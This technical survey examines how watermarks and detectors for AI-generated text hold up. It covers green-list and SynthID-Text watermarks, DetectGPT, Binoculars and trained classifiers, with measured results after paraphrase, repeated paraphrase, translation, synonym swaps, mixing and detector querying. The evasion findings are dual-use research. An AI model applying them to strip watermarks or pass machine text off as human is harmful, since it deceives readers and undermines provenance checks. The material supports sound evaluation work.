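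These guarantees don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because each theorem covers only a defined amount and kind of change, and the random walk continues past it. Zhang and colleagues would call such watermarks weak. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) establishes the exact limit for watermarks based on codes. If each symbol of the code can take $q$ values, no such watermark can withstand independent changes to more than a share $1 - 1/q$ of the symbols, and simple constructions work right up to that limit. For bits, the limit is one half, because replacing every bit with a random one changes about half of them and leaves a string unrelated to the key. A detector that flagged such strings would also flag unrelated text. Even a detector allowed to flag half of all random strings can't reliably detect watermarked text changed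 beyond the limit.

Allowing half of the hidden bits to change is generous for text. If each word carried one bit, an editor without the key who replaced a word would change its bit only about half the time, and would have to replace nearly every word to reach the limit. Image watermarks are more fragile. Francati and colleagues found that slightly cropping and resizing pictures with a recent watermark that uses these codes changed about half of the hidden bits and erased the watermark, though the pictures looked the same.

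### Inserted and deleted words

The word-by-word calculation assumes that each word keeps its position. If an editor inserts one word at the start, every later word moves one place, and a detector that compares position with position finds agreement only half the time, as it would with unrelated text. Editing consists largely of insertions and deletions, so much of the work since 2024 has tried to account for them.

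*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) defines a kind of robustness suited to edited text. The watermark must survive any combination of substitutions, insertions and deletions up to a fixed share of the text's length, wherever they occur. Some of its results require a vocabulary that grows with the level of security. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that a watermark can have this kind of robustness and remain undetectable, for text made of bits.

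That theorem is meant to prove that such a watermark can exist, and its parameters are far from practical. The text must contain more than $8\alpha$ bits of entropy per symbol, where $\alpha$ is a parameter of the theorem. A symbol with two values has at most one bit, so $\alpha$ has to stay below about one eighth. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of edits that the watermark tolerates is proportional to $\alpha^7$, which is about one in two million when $\alpha$ is one eighth. The theorem's unstated constants could change this share a good deal, but they would have to be huge for the watermark to survive a normal round of editing. The detector's running time also grows as a power of the security level, with an exponent proportional to $1/\alpha^4$, which is about 4,000 at the same $\alpha$.

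Other recent work adds features but covers fewer kinds of edits. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) addresses the danger that someone fakes a provider's watermark rather than removes it. One of its building blocks hides a whole message in the text and tolerates changes to just under a quarter of the symbols, whichever ones the editor picks. It covers only substitutions and needs text with steady entropy.

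*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives the first binary code that survives edits and lets the provider publish the encoding method without revealing the pattern, but it describes the theory for insertions and deletions as "far from satisfactory". All of these theorems measure editing by the number of symbols that differ between the original and the edited version. A thorough paraphrase changes most symbols and a translation changes practically all of them, so the only proofs for either are negative, and how much of a real watermark survives has to be measured experimentally.

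## Experiments on watermarks after rewriting and translation

Researchers test how ordinary rewriting affects a watermark by watermarking texts, changing them and running the detector again. Most of these experiments use the green-list scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Its detector only counts tokens, so researchers can calculate how much evidence should remain after an edit and compare that with the measurements.

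### The green-list watermark step by step

Before the model chooses a token, the software hashes a secret key together with the preceding token (or the last few). The resulting number looks random but is always the same for the same input. It starts a random number generator that splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the token as usual.

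Raw scores are logarithmic, so a bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^2$, about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% probability and only "grey" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. After "Barack", however, "Obama" is so much more likely than any other token that the bonus changes almost nothing, which protects the quality of the text.

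The detector recomputes the list at each position and counts the green tokens. People who don't know the lists will use green tokens at about the rate $\gamma$. For a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones, the score

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Flagging texts with $z > 4$ gives an FPR of about 3 in 100,000 if tokens behave like independent draws. Repeated phrases break that assumption, because a human text that uses the same name twenty times would supply the same accidental evidence twenty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

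"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tests its scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2 added to the logits of green tokens. The passages had 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with 100 expected by chance. The detector caught 98.4% of them at $z > 4$ and flagged none of the human texts. The missed passages had low entropy, and one of them, a sports report, was nearly a copy of a human text.

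### How editing dilutes the signal

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.25$ and that the model picks green tokens half the time. A passage of 200 tokens then contains 100 green tokens instead of the 50 expected by chance, and $z$ is about 8.2. If an editor who doesn't know the lists replaces a quarter of the tokens at random positions, a position still provides evidence of the watermark only if its own token and every token used in its hash are unchanged. If the hash uses one preceding token, both are unchanged with probability $0.75^2$, or 56%. If it uses four, the probability is $0.75^5$, or 24%.

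Every other position goes back to being green by chance. The excess of 50 green tokens shrinks to about 28 in one case and 12 in the other, and $z$ falls to 4.6 or 1.9. Writing $g$ for the share of green tokens in the unedited text and $s$ for the share of positions that survive,

$$z \approx s\,\frac{(g-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Longer texts help because $z$ grows with the square root of $T$. With 800 tokens instead of 200, the score of 1.9 doubles to 3.9. In this example the average score reaches 4 at $T = 48/s^2$ tokens:

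| Case | Share of positions surviving | Tokens needed for an average $z$ of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 100% | 48 |
| A quarter of tokens replaced, hash uses one preceding token | 56% | 152 |
| A quarter of tokens replaced, hash uses four | 24% | 852 |
| Heavy rewriting | 5% | 19,200 |
| Almost complete rewriting | 1% | 480,000 |

These are averages, so about half of all texts of that length would still score below 4.

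Longer text does not help detection if none of the watermark survives. Translation replaces practically every token, including the preceding tokens used to compute each green list, so the detector's lists are unrelated to the model's choices. The expected share of green tokens is then $\gamma$, and $z$ stays near zero at any length.

The position of the edits also matters. If an editor rewrites 50 tokens in a row and leaves the other 150 alone, $z$ remains about 6 with either hash. Replacing one paragraph of an essay therefore weakens the watermark much less than changing the same number of words throughout.

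Judging by the table, a hash should use as few preceding tokens as possible. But an outsider who collects enough output from such a scheme can work out its lists by counting which words tend to follow which. As a compromise, Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose hashing the new token itself with only one of the last few tokens, selected by a pseudorandom rule. Changing one token in a window of $h$ tokens then has only a $1/h$ chance of altering the result for a later position.

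They also tested something close to this calculation by having a second model replace randomly chosen words in 200-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words lowered AUROC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% removed much more of the watermark, but it tripled the text's average perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the wording is to a language model. If the hash uses one preceding token, 81% of positions should survive a 10% change and 49% a 30% change, which is consistent with the small loss in the first test and the larger loss in the second.

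### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text also starts from a hash of the key and the preceding tokens, four of them in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues. The hash determines a series of scoring functions, usually 30, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a random 0 or 1. The model then draws a large set of candidate tokens, many of them identical, from its own probabilities. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first function, choosing at random if they tie. It pairs the remaining candidates again and compares them under the second function, and so on until one token is left. Thirty rounds of this tournament would require more than a billion candidates, so the software can instead calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities.

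Suppose one round has two possible words, "grey" with a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" with 0.4. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" loses only when both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 0.84. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", so its probability falls to 0.36. In the two cases where the scores are equal, its probability stays at 0.6. The average over the four equally likely cases is 0.6, the same as the original probability.

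The tournament can therefore leave a trace without changing how often the model uses each word on average. The green-list scheme can't, because its bonus always shifts probability towards green tokens, which makes the model's most natural word slightly less frequent when several are plausible. In a live comparison of about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, user ratings did not differ significantly with and without SynthID-Text. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two candidates per match, which gives a stronger signal but lowers quality.

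The detector averages the 0s and 1s that a text's tokens receive under all the functions. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and slightly higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with an earlier method that also preserves the probabilities, using open models' answers to questions from a Reddit forum. At an FPR of 1% and the same text length, SynthID-Text detected more of the marked texts, especially when entropy was low. They also let the detector abstain on uncertain texts, which keeps errors low but leaves some texts unclassified.

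None of these advantages protects the hash. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 24% of the positions keep their evidence, regardless of the tournament. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits and paraphrase weaken the watermark, but add that paraphrase usually changes the text significantly. They also found that the watermark performs consistently across the languages the model writes in, but this doesn't show that it survives translation. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, found that paraphrase, back-translation and pasting passages into other text can each weaken detection significantly.

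### Paraphrase by programs and by people

Several of the green-list scheme's inventors ran the most detailed test of it. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) watermarked text from LLaMA, an open model released in 2023, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, a bonus of 2 and one preceding token in the hash. They rewrote the passages with GPT-3.5, a model then behind ChatGPT, and with DIPPER, the paraphrasing model built by Krishna and colleagues. They tried several instructions for GPT-3.5 and kept the most effective.

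Before rewriting, AUROC was above 0.999. Rewriting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 on passages of about 200 tokens and by less than 0.1 on passages of 600 tokens, even though DIPPER shortened the longer ones to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300. GPT-3.5 often summarized long passages instead of paraphrasing them, which left the detector with less text as well as fewer surviving patterns.

If the scores of marked and unmarked texts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 would correspond to a TPR of about 30% at an FPR of 1%. The same results therefore support both the claim that a watermark usually survives one paraphrase and the claim that a detector with a strict threshold may miss most paraphrased passages of a few hundred tokens.

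For the human test, the researchers recruited 14 graduate students with writing experience. Each received different watermarked passages and had to rewrite them to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The best could win one of three $100 gift certificates. A program that measures similarity of meaning scored all the rewritten texts well above 0.7, the level associated with expert paraphrase, so the writers had largely kept the meaning.

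People who rewrote the passages weakened the watermark more than either program did, but the average score still reached the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 ($z \approx 4.3$) after about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words. The formula implies that about 31% or 32% of the tokens were still green, against the 25% expected by chance. People keep names, technical terms and set phrases when they rewrite a passage, and these were enough to leave a small excess of green tokens.

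The 800 tokens are an average, and writers differed widely. Some left so little of the watermark that detecting it would take a longer text. Many school answers and nearly all online reviews are shorter than 800 tokens, which is about 600 words. The writers also had to keep the passages' length and content, and a student who restructures an essay or drops half of it would probably remove more of the watermark.

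### Marked passages inside longer documents

Copying a watermarked paragraph into a human-written text dilutes the signal without changing any watermarked word. The human-written tokens are green at the ordinary rate $\gamma$, so they add chance variation but no evidence. If 100 of a document's 1,000 tokens are watermarked, then under the same assumptions as in the dilution example, $z$ is about 1.8 for the whole document and 5.8 for those 100 tokens alone.

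Kirchenbauer and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. It searches for the continuous stretch of the document with the highest $z$ instead of scoring the whole text. Checking many stretches makes a high score in human writing more likely by chance, so the detector needs a higher threshold for the same FPR.

In the paper's mixing tests, 150 watermarked tokens in a 600-token passage (25%) gave an AUROC above 0.95. A later part of the paper reports an AUROC below 0.85 for a mixture with 25% watermarked text, but that result would fit a 10% share better. When 10% of a 1,000-token document was watermarked, searching for the highest-scoring stretch worked much better than scoring the whole document, and the gap was largest in the hardest tests.

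Splitting the same amount of watermarked text into three pieces makes detection harder for this detector, because each piece must stand out by itself or the stretch must include the human text between them. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark on machine paraphrases but did worse on these mixed documents, because the surrounding human text makes the document less similar to the stored answer. The experiments tested paraphrasing and mixing separately, but an editor with a document of uncertain origin may have to deal with both.

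### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Sadasivan and colleagues got a much less favourable result for the green-list scheme by running the paraphraser several times, each time on its own previous output. They gave an OPT model roughly the first 300 tokens of each of 1,000 news articles and had it write a watermarked continuation of about 300 tokens. The article's own next 300 tokens served as the human comparison. DIPPER or a chat version of Llama 2 then rewrote each continuation up to five times.

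For the larger OPT model, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 99.8% before rewriting. One round of rewriting lowered it to 80.7% with DIPPER and 54.6% with Llama 2. After two rounds it was below 50% in every setting, and after five it was below 20%. In the worst case the paper highlights, it fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Passages of 50 or 100 tokens became practically impossible to tell from unmarked ones.

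The effectiveness of repeated paraphrasing follows from the dilution formula. If each round left half of the remaining positions intact, five rounds would leave about 3%. The text in the earlier example would then need about 49,000 tokens for an average $z$ of 4, compared with 192 after one round. Real paraphrasers probably remove the signal more slowly, because names and fixed expressions tend to survive every round.

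Five rounds of rewriting also changed the meaning somewhat. Paid raters gave the DIPPER versions an average of 4.0 out of 5 for preserving the content and 4.1 for grammar and quality. The share that scored 4 or 5 for content fell from 70% after one round to 61% after five. In a test of how much information remained, a model answered questions about 200 factual passages with 97% accuracy before rewriting and 95.5% after five rounds. Such losses matter more to a scientist, who would have to check every sentence, than to a spammer.

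Someone who can query the detector can evade it more effectively. When Sadasivan and colleagues picked the version of each passage with the lowest detector score, the TPR for the smaller OPT model fell from 99.8% to 4.0%. A public watermark checker therefore helps honest users but also lets people trying to evade detection check whether a rewrite has worked.

Sadasivan and colleagues and the scheme's inventors tested the same watermark, and their studies differ mainly in test conditions and measures. The inventors emphasize a single paraphrase, texts of 600 to 1,000 tokens and AUROC, while Sadasivan and colleagues emphasize repeated paraphrase, 300 tokens and a strict threshold. The formula accounts for both results. The watermark will probably remain detectable in a long answer run through a paraphrasing tool once, but probably not in a short answer paraphrased repeatedly.

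### Three schemes compared in 2026

The schemes also respond differently to the same edit. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied nine kinds of change to texts from three watermarks, using 100 writing prompts for each. One was SynthID-Text. Another was Unigram, a green-list variant that uses the same list at every position, regardless of the preceding tokens. The third, by Fairoze and colleagues, hides a digital signature in the text that anyone can verify without a secret key.

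The signature didn't survive any change, including swapping neighbouring words. This is consistent with the cryptographic constructions that lose the evidence of a watermark when an editor changes a single word in the wrong place.

For the other two schemes, Unigram and SynthID-Text, Ng and colleagues report that most changes failed to evade detection. Back-translation succeeded in only 2% to 5% of cases, and synonym replacement in 1% for Unigram and 11% for SynthID-Text. But they counted a success only if the score fell below 0 for Unigram or 0.5 for SynthID-Text, which is roughly the average score of unmarked text. These thresholds are too low for practical use, because they would flag about a third of unmarked texts with Unigram and half with SynthID-Text.

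The table uses their published averages and standard deviations to give rough estimates at a more realistic threshold, one that flags 1% of unmarked texts. The estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Change | Unigram: average $z$ | Unigram: estimated TPR | SynthID-Text: average score | SynthID-Text: estimated TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 97% | 0.563 | 99% |
| Some neighbouring words swapped | 7.31 | 93% | 0.512 | 15% |
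| Up to 10% of tokens deleted | 6.08 | 90% | 0.514 | 20% |
| Up to 30% replaced by synonyms | 5.46 | 85% | 0.510 | 10% |
| Back-translation through German | 6.30 | 85% | 0.526 | 60% |
| Unmarked text | −0.52 | 1% | 0.501 | 1% |

On this reading, small scattered edits nearly erase SynthID-Text's signal and leave most of Unigram's. The dilution example would predict this, since SynthID-Text's hash uses four preceding tokens and Unigram's uses none. Back-translation weakened SynthID-Text's signal less than the word edits did, probably because whole phrases come back unchanged. The estimates are rough because they rest on 100 texts per scheme and scores rounded to three decimals. They also use the plain average as SynthID-Text's detector, and Dathathri and colleagues report that some other scoring methods detect more.

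The word edits were also crude. After synonym replacement, a grammar checker found about 24 errors per SynthID-Text passage, up from about 2, so few people would hand in the result. The experiment didn't test careful human editing, which would make fewer changes and leave fewer errors.

Unigram is robust, but its false positives are harder to control, because a word that happens to be green counts every time a person uses it. The $z$ scores of unmarked texts should have a standard deviation of 1, but Ng and colleagues measured 1.39. If that held more widely, about 6 in 10,000 unmarked texts would score above 4, nearly twenty times the calculated rate.

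The paraphrasing model Pegasus weakened Unigram the most, lowering the average $z$ to 0.93. With SynthID-Text the average score was still 0.538, but the scores varied more than four times as much as those of unmarked texts, and the grammar checker found almost no errors. Both are signs that Pegasus had shortened the passages a great deal. Some of its effect on Unigram is therefore probably due to shorter text, and a test of paraphrase should separate this from the effect of changed wording.

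### Translation

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, measured how much of a watermark remains after text is translated. Two open models, Baichuan-7B and Llama 2, wrote 200-token answers to 500 English prompts, and GPT-3.5 translated the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The study compared three watermarking schemes: the green-list scheme, a variant of it that keeps the model's average probabilities unchanged, and SIR, which is based on meaning.

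Translation removed almost all of the green-list signal. Scores before and after translation differed by an average of 93% for Baichuan and 90% for Llama 2, where a complete loss would give 100%. The correlation between the two scores was 0.05 for Baichuan and 0.10 for Llama 2, so a strongly marked English text was hardly more likely than a weakly marked one to produce a high-scoring translation.

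French and German did no better than Chinese and Japanese, although they share many words and names with English. A shared name may remain the same token after translation, but the hash depends on the tokens before it, which change. The hash used by He et al. depends on four preceding tokens, so even a short phrase that survived intact would often no longer provide evidence of the watermark.

Back-translation affects a watermark more like paraphrase than like one-way translation. A translator that takes an English text into Chinese and back tends to return to the same common expressions, so some of the original token sequences reappear. He and colleagues found that more of the watermark survived this round trip, or a single paraphrase, than survived when the model wrote its answer in Chinese and GPT-3.5 translated it into English. In that case, there was no watermarked English text whose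 token sequences could reappear.

In that case, tested on summaries and answers averaging about 200 tokens, AUROC was 0.61 for the green-list scheme, 0.54 for the variant that preserves probabilities and 0.67 for SIR. Quality, measured by overlap with reference texts, didn't suffer much. For the green-list scheme, single-word overlap rose from 14.2 to 19.0 on the summaries and fell from 19.0 to 18.2 on the answers. He et al. suspect that the gain came from Baichuan writing better in Chinese.

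Translation can remove a watermark even when no one intends to deceive. For example, if someone writes in Chinese with a watermarked model and then uses another company's translator for an English-speaking colleague, the English text has practically no watermark.

### Watermarks that depend on meaning

A semantic watermark ties its signal to the meaning of a text instead of its exact tokens, so that the signal can survive rewriting. SIR (semantic invariant robust watermark) keeps the green list but chooses it differently. A separate embedding model turns the text so far into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small trained network turns those numbers into a bonus or a penalty for every token in the vocabulary.

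The training aims to make two texts produce similar lists to the extent that they have similar meanings. If $E(x)$ is the embedding of a text $x$ and $\Delta(x)$ the list of bonuses and penalties that follows it, the network learns to reduce

$$\left|\,\mathrm{Sim}(E(x), E(y)) - \mathrm{Sim}(\Delta(x), \Delta(y))\,\right|,$$

where Sim measures similarity. An editor who rewords the beginning of a sentence then barely changes the green list for its end, and the words that remain there still count as evidence. In the terms of the dilution example, a position needs its own token to survive but no longer needs the exact tokens before it.

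SIR doesn't protect a word that the editor or translator replaces. If "cold" is green, "chilly" may be red, and so may the Chinese word for "cold". X-SIR, proposed by He and colleagues, therefore aims to give all words with the same meaning the same colour. It connects two tokens whenever a bilingual dictionary lists one as a translation of the other, and assigns one colour to each connected group. A green word then stays green in translation, provided that the embedding model gives the preceding text and its translation similar embeddings.

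In the translation tests, SIR did slightly better than the green-list scheme. The average correlation between its scores before and after translation was 0.28 for Baichuan and 0.21 for Llama 2, and the scores still changed by 90% and 84%. X-SIR made a larger difference. In the tests with Chinese and Japanese, its AUROC was on average 0.22 higher than SIR's, and its TPR was 45 percentage points higher. The study measured TPR at an FPR of 10%, which is far too high for accusing anyone, so the gain at a strict threshold is probably smaller.

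Text quality was measured by overlap with reference texts. On summaries, the scores were 13.3 for SIR, 15.7 for X-SIR and 14.2 for the green-list scheme. On answers to questions, they were 17.0, 16.8 and 19.0, in the same order. The differences are small and the measure is crude, but the scores give some reason to expect a loss of quality on open questions. X-SIR detected unedited text about as well as SIR and paraphrased text slightly better.

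The design also requires the provider to run an embedding model while the main model writes, and again whenever somebody checks a text. Meaning changes slowly from one word to the next, so neighbouring positions get nearly the same green list. Someone writing about a topic that involves many green words could therefore score high throughout a text, and the simple formula for $z$, which assumes independent draws, would understate the risk of a false positive. The provider would have to set the threshold on samples of human writing, which creates the same problem with unfamiliar topics that trained detectors have.

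X-SIR's gains also depend on the languages. For French and German, it improved the correlation between scores but not the amount of signal that survived. He and colleagues attribute this to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers Chinese and Japanese better. The dictionary contains only whole words, so tokens that are parts of words are left out of the groups. A model that splits words finely would therefore gain less.

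SynGuard, by Han and colleagues, combines SIR with SynthID-Text to mark both the meaning and the wording. This could preserve the strong wording signal in unedited text and keep some signal after a paraphrase. But both parts rely on word choice, so a rewriter who replaces enough words can remove the evidence. SemStamp marks whole sentences instead of tokens. A 200-token answer has only about ten sentences, so each has to carry much more of the evidence than a single token does.

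## Experiments on detectors that need no watermark

Unlike watermark detectors, zero-shot and trained detectors rely on patterns that occur naturally in a model's writing, mainly a preference for probable words. Rewriting can remove these patterns from AI text, even if the rewriter doesn't know about them. It can also add them to human-written text, an effect most experiments before 2026 did not measure.

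### Scores built from a model's probabilities

The simplest zero-shot score, the average log probability of a text's tokens, is also called the average log-likelihood. With $p$ for the scoring model's probabilities and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before $x_t$, the score for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the average log-probability and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so a higher average means more predictable text. The subject also affects the average. If somebody asks a model for a story about a capybara that studies astrophysics, the story has to contain improbable words and may score like human writing. Hans and colleagues named this the capybara problem. To correct for it, later scores compare a text's probability with the probability expected of a text on the same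 subject.

DetectGPT makes that comparison with reworded copies. A second model blanks out short stretches of the passage and fills them in again, producing $K$ slightly different versions $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_K$. The score is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(\tilde{x}_k).$$

Text from a model tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so nearly every small change makes it less probable and $d$ is large. Changes to human text lower its probability less on average, because it already contains improbable words. "Curvature" means how sharply the probability falls away around the passage. The altered copies keep the passage's subject, so the subject's effect on probability mostly cancels out, but the method has to produce and score about a hundred copies of each passage.

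Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar comparison from one pass of the scoring model. At each position it keeps the original preceding words and calculates the average log probability $\mu_t$ of a token drawn from the model's own predictions, along with the variance $\sigma_t^2$. With $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$d(x) = \frac{\sum_{t}\left[\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2}}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

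If "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, $\mu_t$ is −0.67. Choosing "grey" adds 0.16 to the top of the fraction and choosing "overcast" subtracts 0.24. If the scoring model had written the text by sampling from its own probabilities, these gains and losses would cancel and $d$ would be near zero. Assistants such as ChatGPT pick probable words more consistently than such sampling does, so their text scores well above zero. In a sample of 200 texts, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports an average $d$ of 4.56 for AI text and −0.24 for human text.

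Binoculars divides instead of subtracting, and uses two closely related models, $p$ and $q$:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The top of the fraction measures how improbable the text's actual words are under $p$. The bottom measures how improbable words drawn from $q$ would be at the same positions. An unusual subject raises both, so the ratio changes little. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025), human text had a median ratio of about 1.0, and texts with a ratio below 0.901 counted as AI-generated.

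### What a trained detector learns

A trained detector learns how to score text from examples, rather than using a formula chosen in advance. It gives each text $x$ a score $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights to reduce $-\log D(x)$ on AI examples and $-\log(1 - D(x))$ on human ones. It can use any regularity that separates the two sets, including sentence rhythm, punctuation and the order of points, without anyone having to identify them.

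How well a classifier detects AI-generated text depends heavily on its training examples. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a RoBERTa classifier trained only on GPT-2 output. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, it caught more than 95% of GPT-2 texts in each of five kinds of writing, but only 25% to 42% of GPT-4 texts.

RADAR, a detector from 2023, is trained against a paraphrasing model that rewrites AI text and is rewarded when the detector rates the result as human. The detector then trains on the rewritten texts, and the two models continue to train in turn. RADAR should therefore cope better with paraphrase than a classifier trained only on unaltered text. This training doesn't protect it from unfamiliar kinds of writing. In the same tests, it caught at least 96% of ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts in the styles of books and news but under 1% of their film reviews.

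### Why a synonym can defeat one detector and not another

Suppose the scoring model gives "grey" a probability of 0.4 and "leaden" 0.01. Replacing "grey" with "leaden" lowers that token's log probability from −0.9 to −4.6. If an editor swaps a fifth of the words in an AI text and each swap lowers the log probability by 3 on average, the text's average log probability falls by 0.6.

The same edit can move an AI-generated text across Binoculars' threshold. Suppose the numerator of its score averages 1.6 per token and the denominator 2.0, for a ratio of 0.8. The word swaps raise the numerator to 2.2. The denominator depends on the swapped words only as context, so it might rise only to 2.1, making the ratio 1.05, a typical human value. Such swaps raise the scores of human text less, because a person's original words were more likely to be improbable already, so the scores of the two groups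 move closer together.

If a trained detector relies on sentence structure and connecting phrases, nearly all the evidence it uses remains when a word is swapped for a synonym, such as "leaden" for "grey", but it may be sensitive to other changes. When Shill and Nandi added paragraph breaks to AI texts, the share caught by a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT answers fell from 23% to 1%, at a 1% false positive rate. The share caught by another detector, Binoculars, fell only from 74% to 72%.

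### The paraphrase experiment of 2023

Krishna and colleagues made paraphrase a standard test for detectors. They trained their paraphraser, DIPPER, on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. Two translators of a paragraph choose different words and divide the sentences differently, so DIPPER learned to reword whole paragraphs. The researchers then had three models write 300-token passages and paraphrased each passage once.

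At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of text from GPT-2's largest version, but only 28.7% after the mildest paraphrase and 4.6% after the strongest. About 94% of the strongest paraphrases still passed the test of similar meaning based on human translations. Detection of a green-list watermark fell less, from 100% to 57.2%.

These figures are for a 2019 model, and DetectGPT hardly worked on larger ones even before paraphrase. It caught 14.3% of unaltered text from OPT-13B. On GPT-3.5 it caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, so Krishna and colleagues raised the rate to 20% to show any effect. They recommended against using any of the detectors they tested except the watermark.

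One result differed from the rest. RankGen, a model trained to recognise good continuations of a text, flagged 13.5% of the GPT-2 passages before paraphrase and 28.5% after the strongest paraphrase. Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to the paraphrases being poorer continuations. RankGen was a poor detector, but its result was an early case of rewriting making AI text easier to detect.

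### Searching the provider's log

Krishna and colleagues proposed countering paraphrase with retrieval, in which the provider searches a log of its model's past answers for a match. The AUROC bound is less of an obstacle here, because the log contains information that the text alone does not. The researchers compared a search by embeddings, which represent a text's meaning, with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Against the strongest paraphrases, with 3,000 GPT-2 answers in the log, BM25 detected 97.8% of the paraphrased texts and the embedding search 87.7%. BM25 probably did better because names and technical terms usually survive a paraphrase.

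Krishna and colleagues also searched stores of 15 million generated passages. At a 1% FPR, BM25 found 97.3% of the paraphrased passages in the style of published books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With one million stored passages, it had found 98.3% and 90.0%. Each doubling of the store therefore lowered the detection rate for the Wikipedia-style texts by about 2.5 percentage points. They estimate that a service with five million queries a day would store almost two billion answers in a year, about seven more doublings. At the same rate of loss, retrieval would find roughly 63% of the Wikipedia-style paraphrases and 95% of the book-style ones. That is a long extrapolation, and better search methods might slow the loss. A teacher could also limit the search to answers from the weeks in which the class had the assignment.

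Retrieval has gaps that a bigger computer wouldn't close:

- Short texts resemble too many stored answers. BM25 found under a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and its results levelled off at about 50.
- Models sometimes reproduce famous passages word for word. Somebody who quotes the Gettysburg Address could match a stored answer, so the provider would also have to search the model's training data.
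- A search that counts shared words can't match a translation into another language. A search by meaning might, if its model covers both languages.
- A person with access to the search service could keep rewriting until the match disappears, although the provider can limit the number of queries or admit only verified users.

Users may also have a legal right to have their data deleted. Krishna and colleagues think detection would justify keeping the answers for a time, but this is their reading of European privacy law, not a ruling.

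### Larger tests and newer models

Dugan and colleagues built the RAID benchmark from 11 generators and eight kinds of writing, with 11 ways of altering the text. They set each detector's threshold at a lenient 5% false positive rate and found that the effect of paraphrase varied by detector. Binoculars detected 79.6% of AI text before one pass of the paraphraser DIPPER and 80.3% after. RADAR fell from 70.9% to 67.3%, and GLTR, an older detector based on how a model ranks each word, fell from 62.6% to 47.2%. The RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text rose from 56.7% to 72.9%. Swapping words for synonyms cut Binoculars to 43.5% but RADAR only to 67.5%.

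Dugan and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa classifier improved because GPT-2, RoBERTa and the model inside DIPPER are of about the same age and were trained on similar data, so paraphrasing made other models' text more like the kind the classifier was trained to detect.

In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on text from four assistants, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. Paraphrase, back-translation and polishing by a model, treated as one group, reduced the zero-shot detectors' average AUROC by 15.67%, from 0.777 on unaltered text. Classifiers trained on the same kinds of altered text did far better, with F1 scores (which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of AI texts caught) between 96% and 99%. On kinds of alteration missing from their training, they scored between 73% and 92%. Shill and Nandi later found that a third of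 the "human" records in one of DetectRL's prepared test sets, and in the matching training set, contained machine text, so results that rely on those two sets are doubtful.

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from the same group, covers eight languages and newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It pools three kinds of paraphraser with back-translation. Binoculars, with its threshold set at a 1% FPR, had an average F1 of 59.8% before rewriting and 41.1% after. The average is over the human and AI classes, so always answering "human" would score about 33% on a balanced test. If the classes were equal in size and the FPR really was 1%, the two scores correspond to TPRs of roughly 30% and 8%.

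Trained classifiers again did best, with an average F1 of about 95% across all the tests at their best threshold. However, they were trained on two thirds of the same benchmark, and their performance dropped more than that of the zero-shot detectors on languages missing from their training data.

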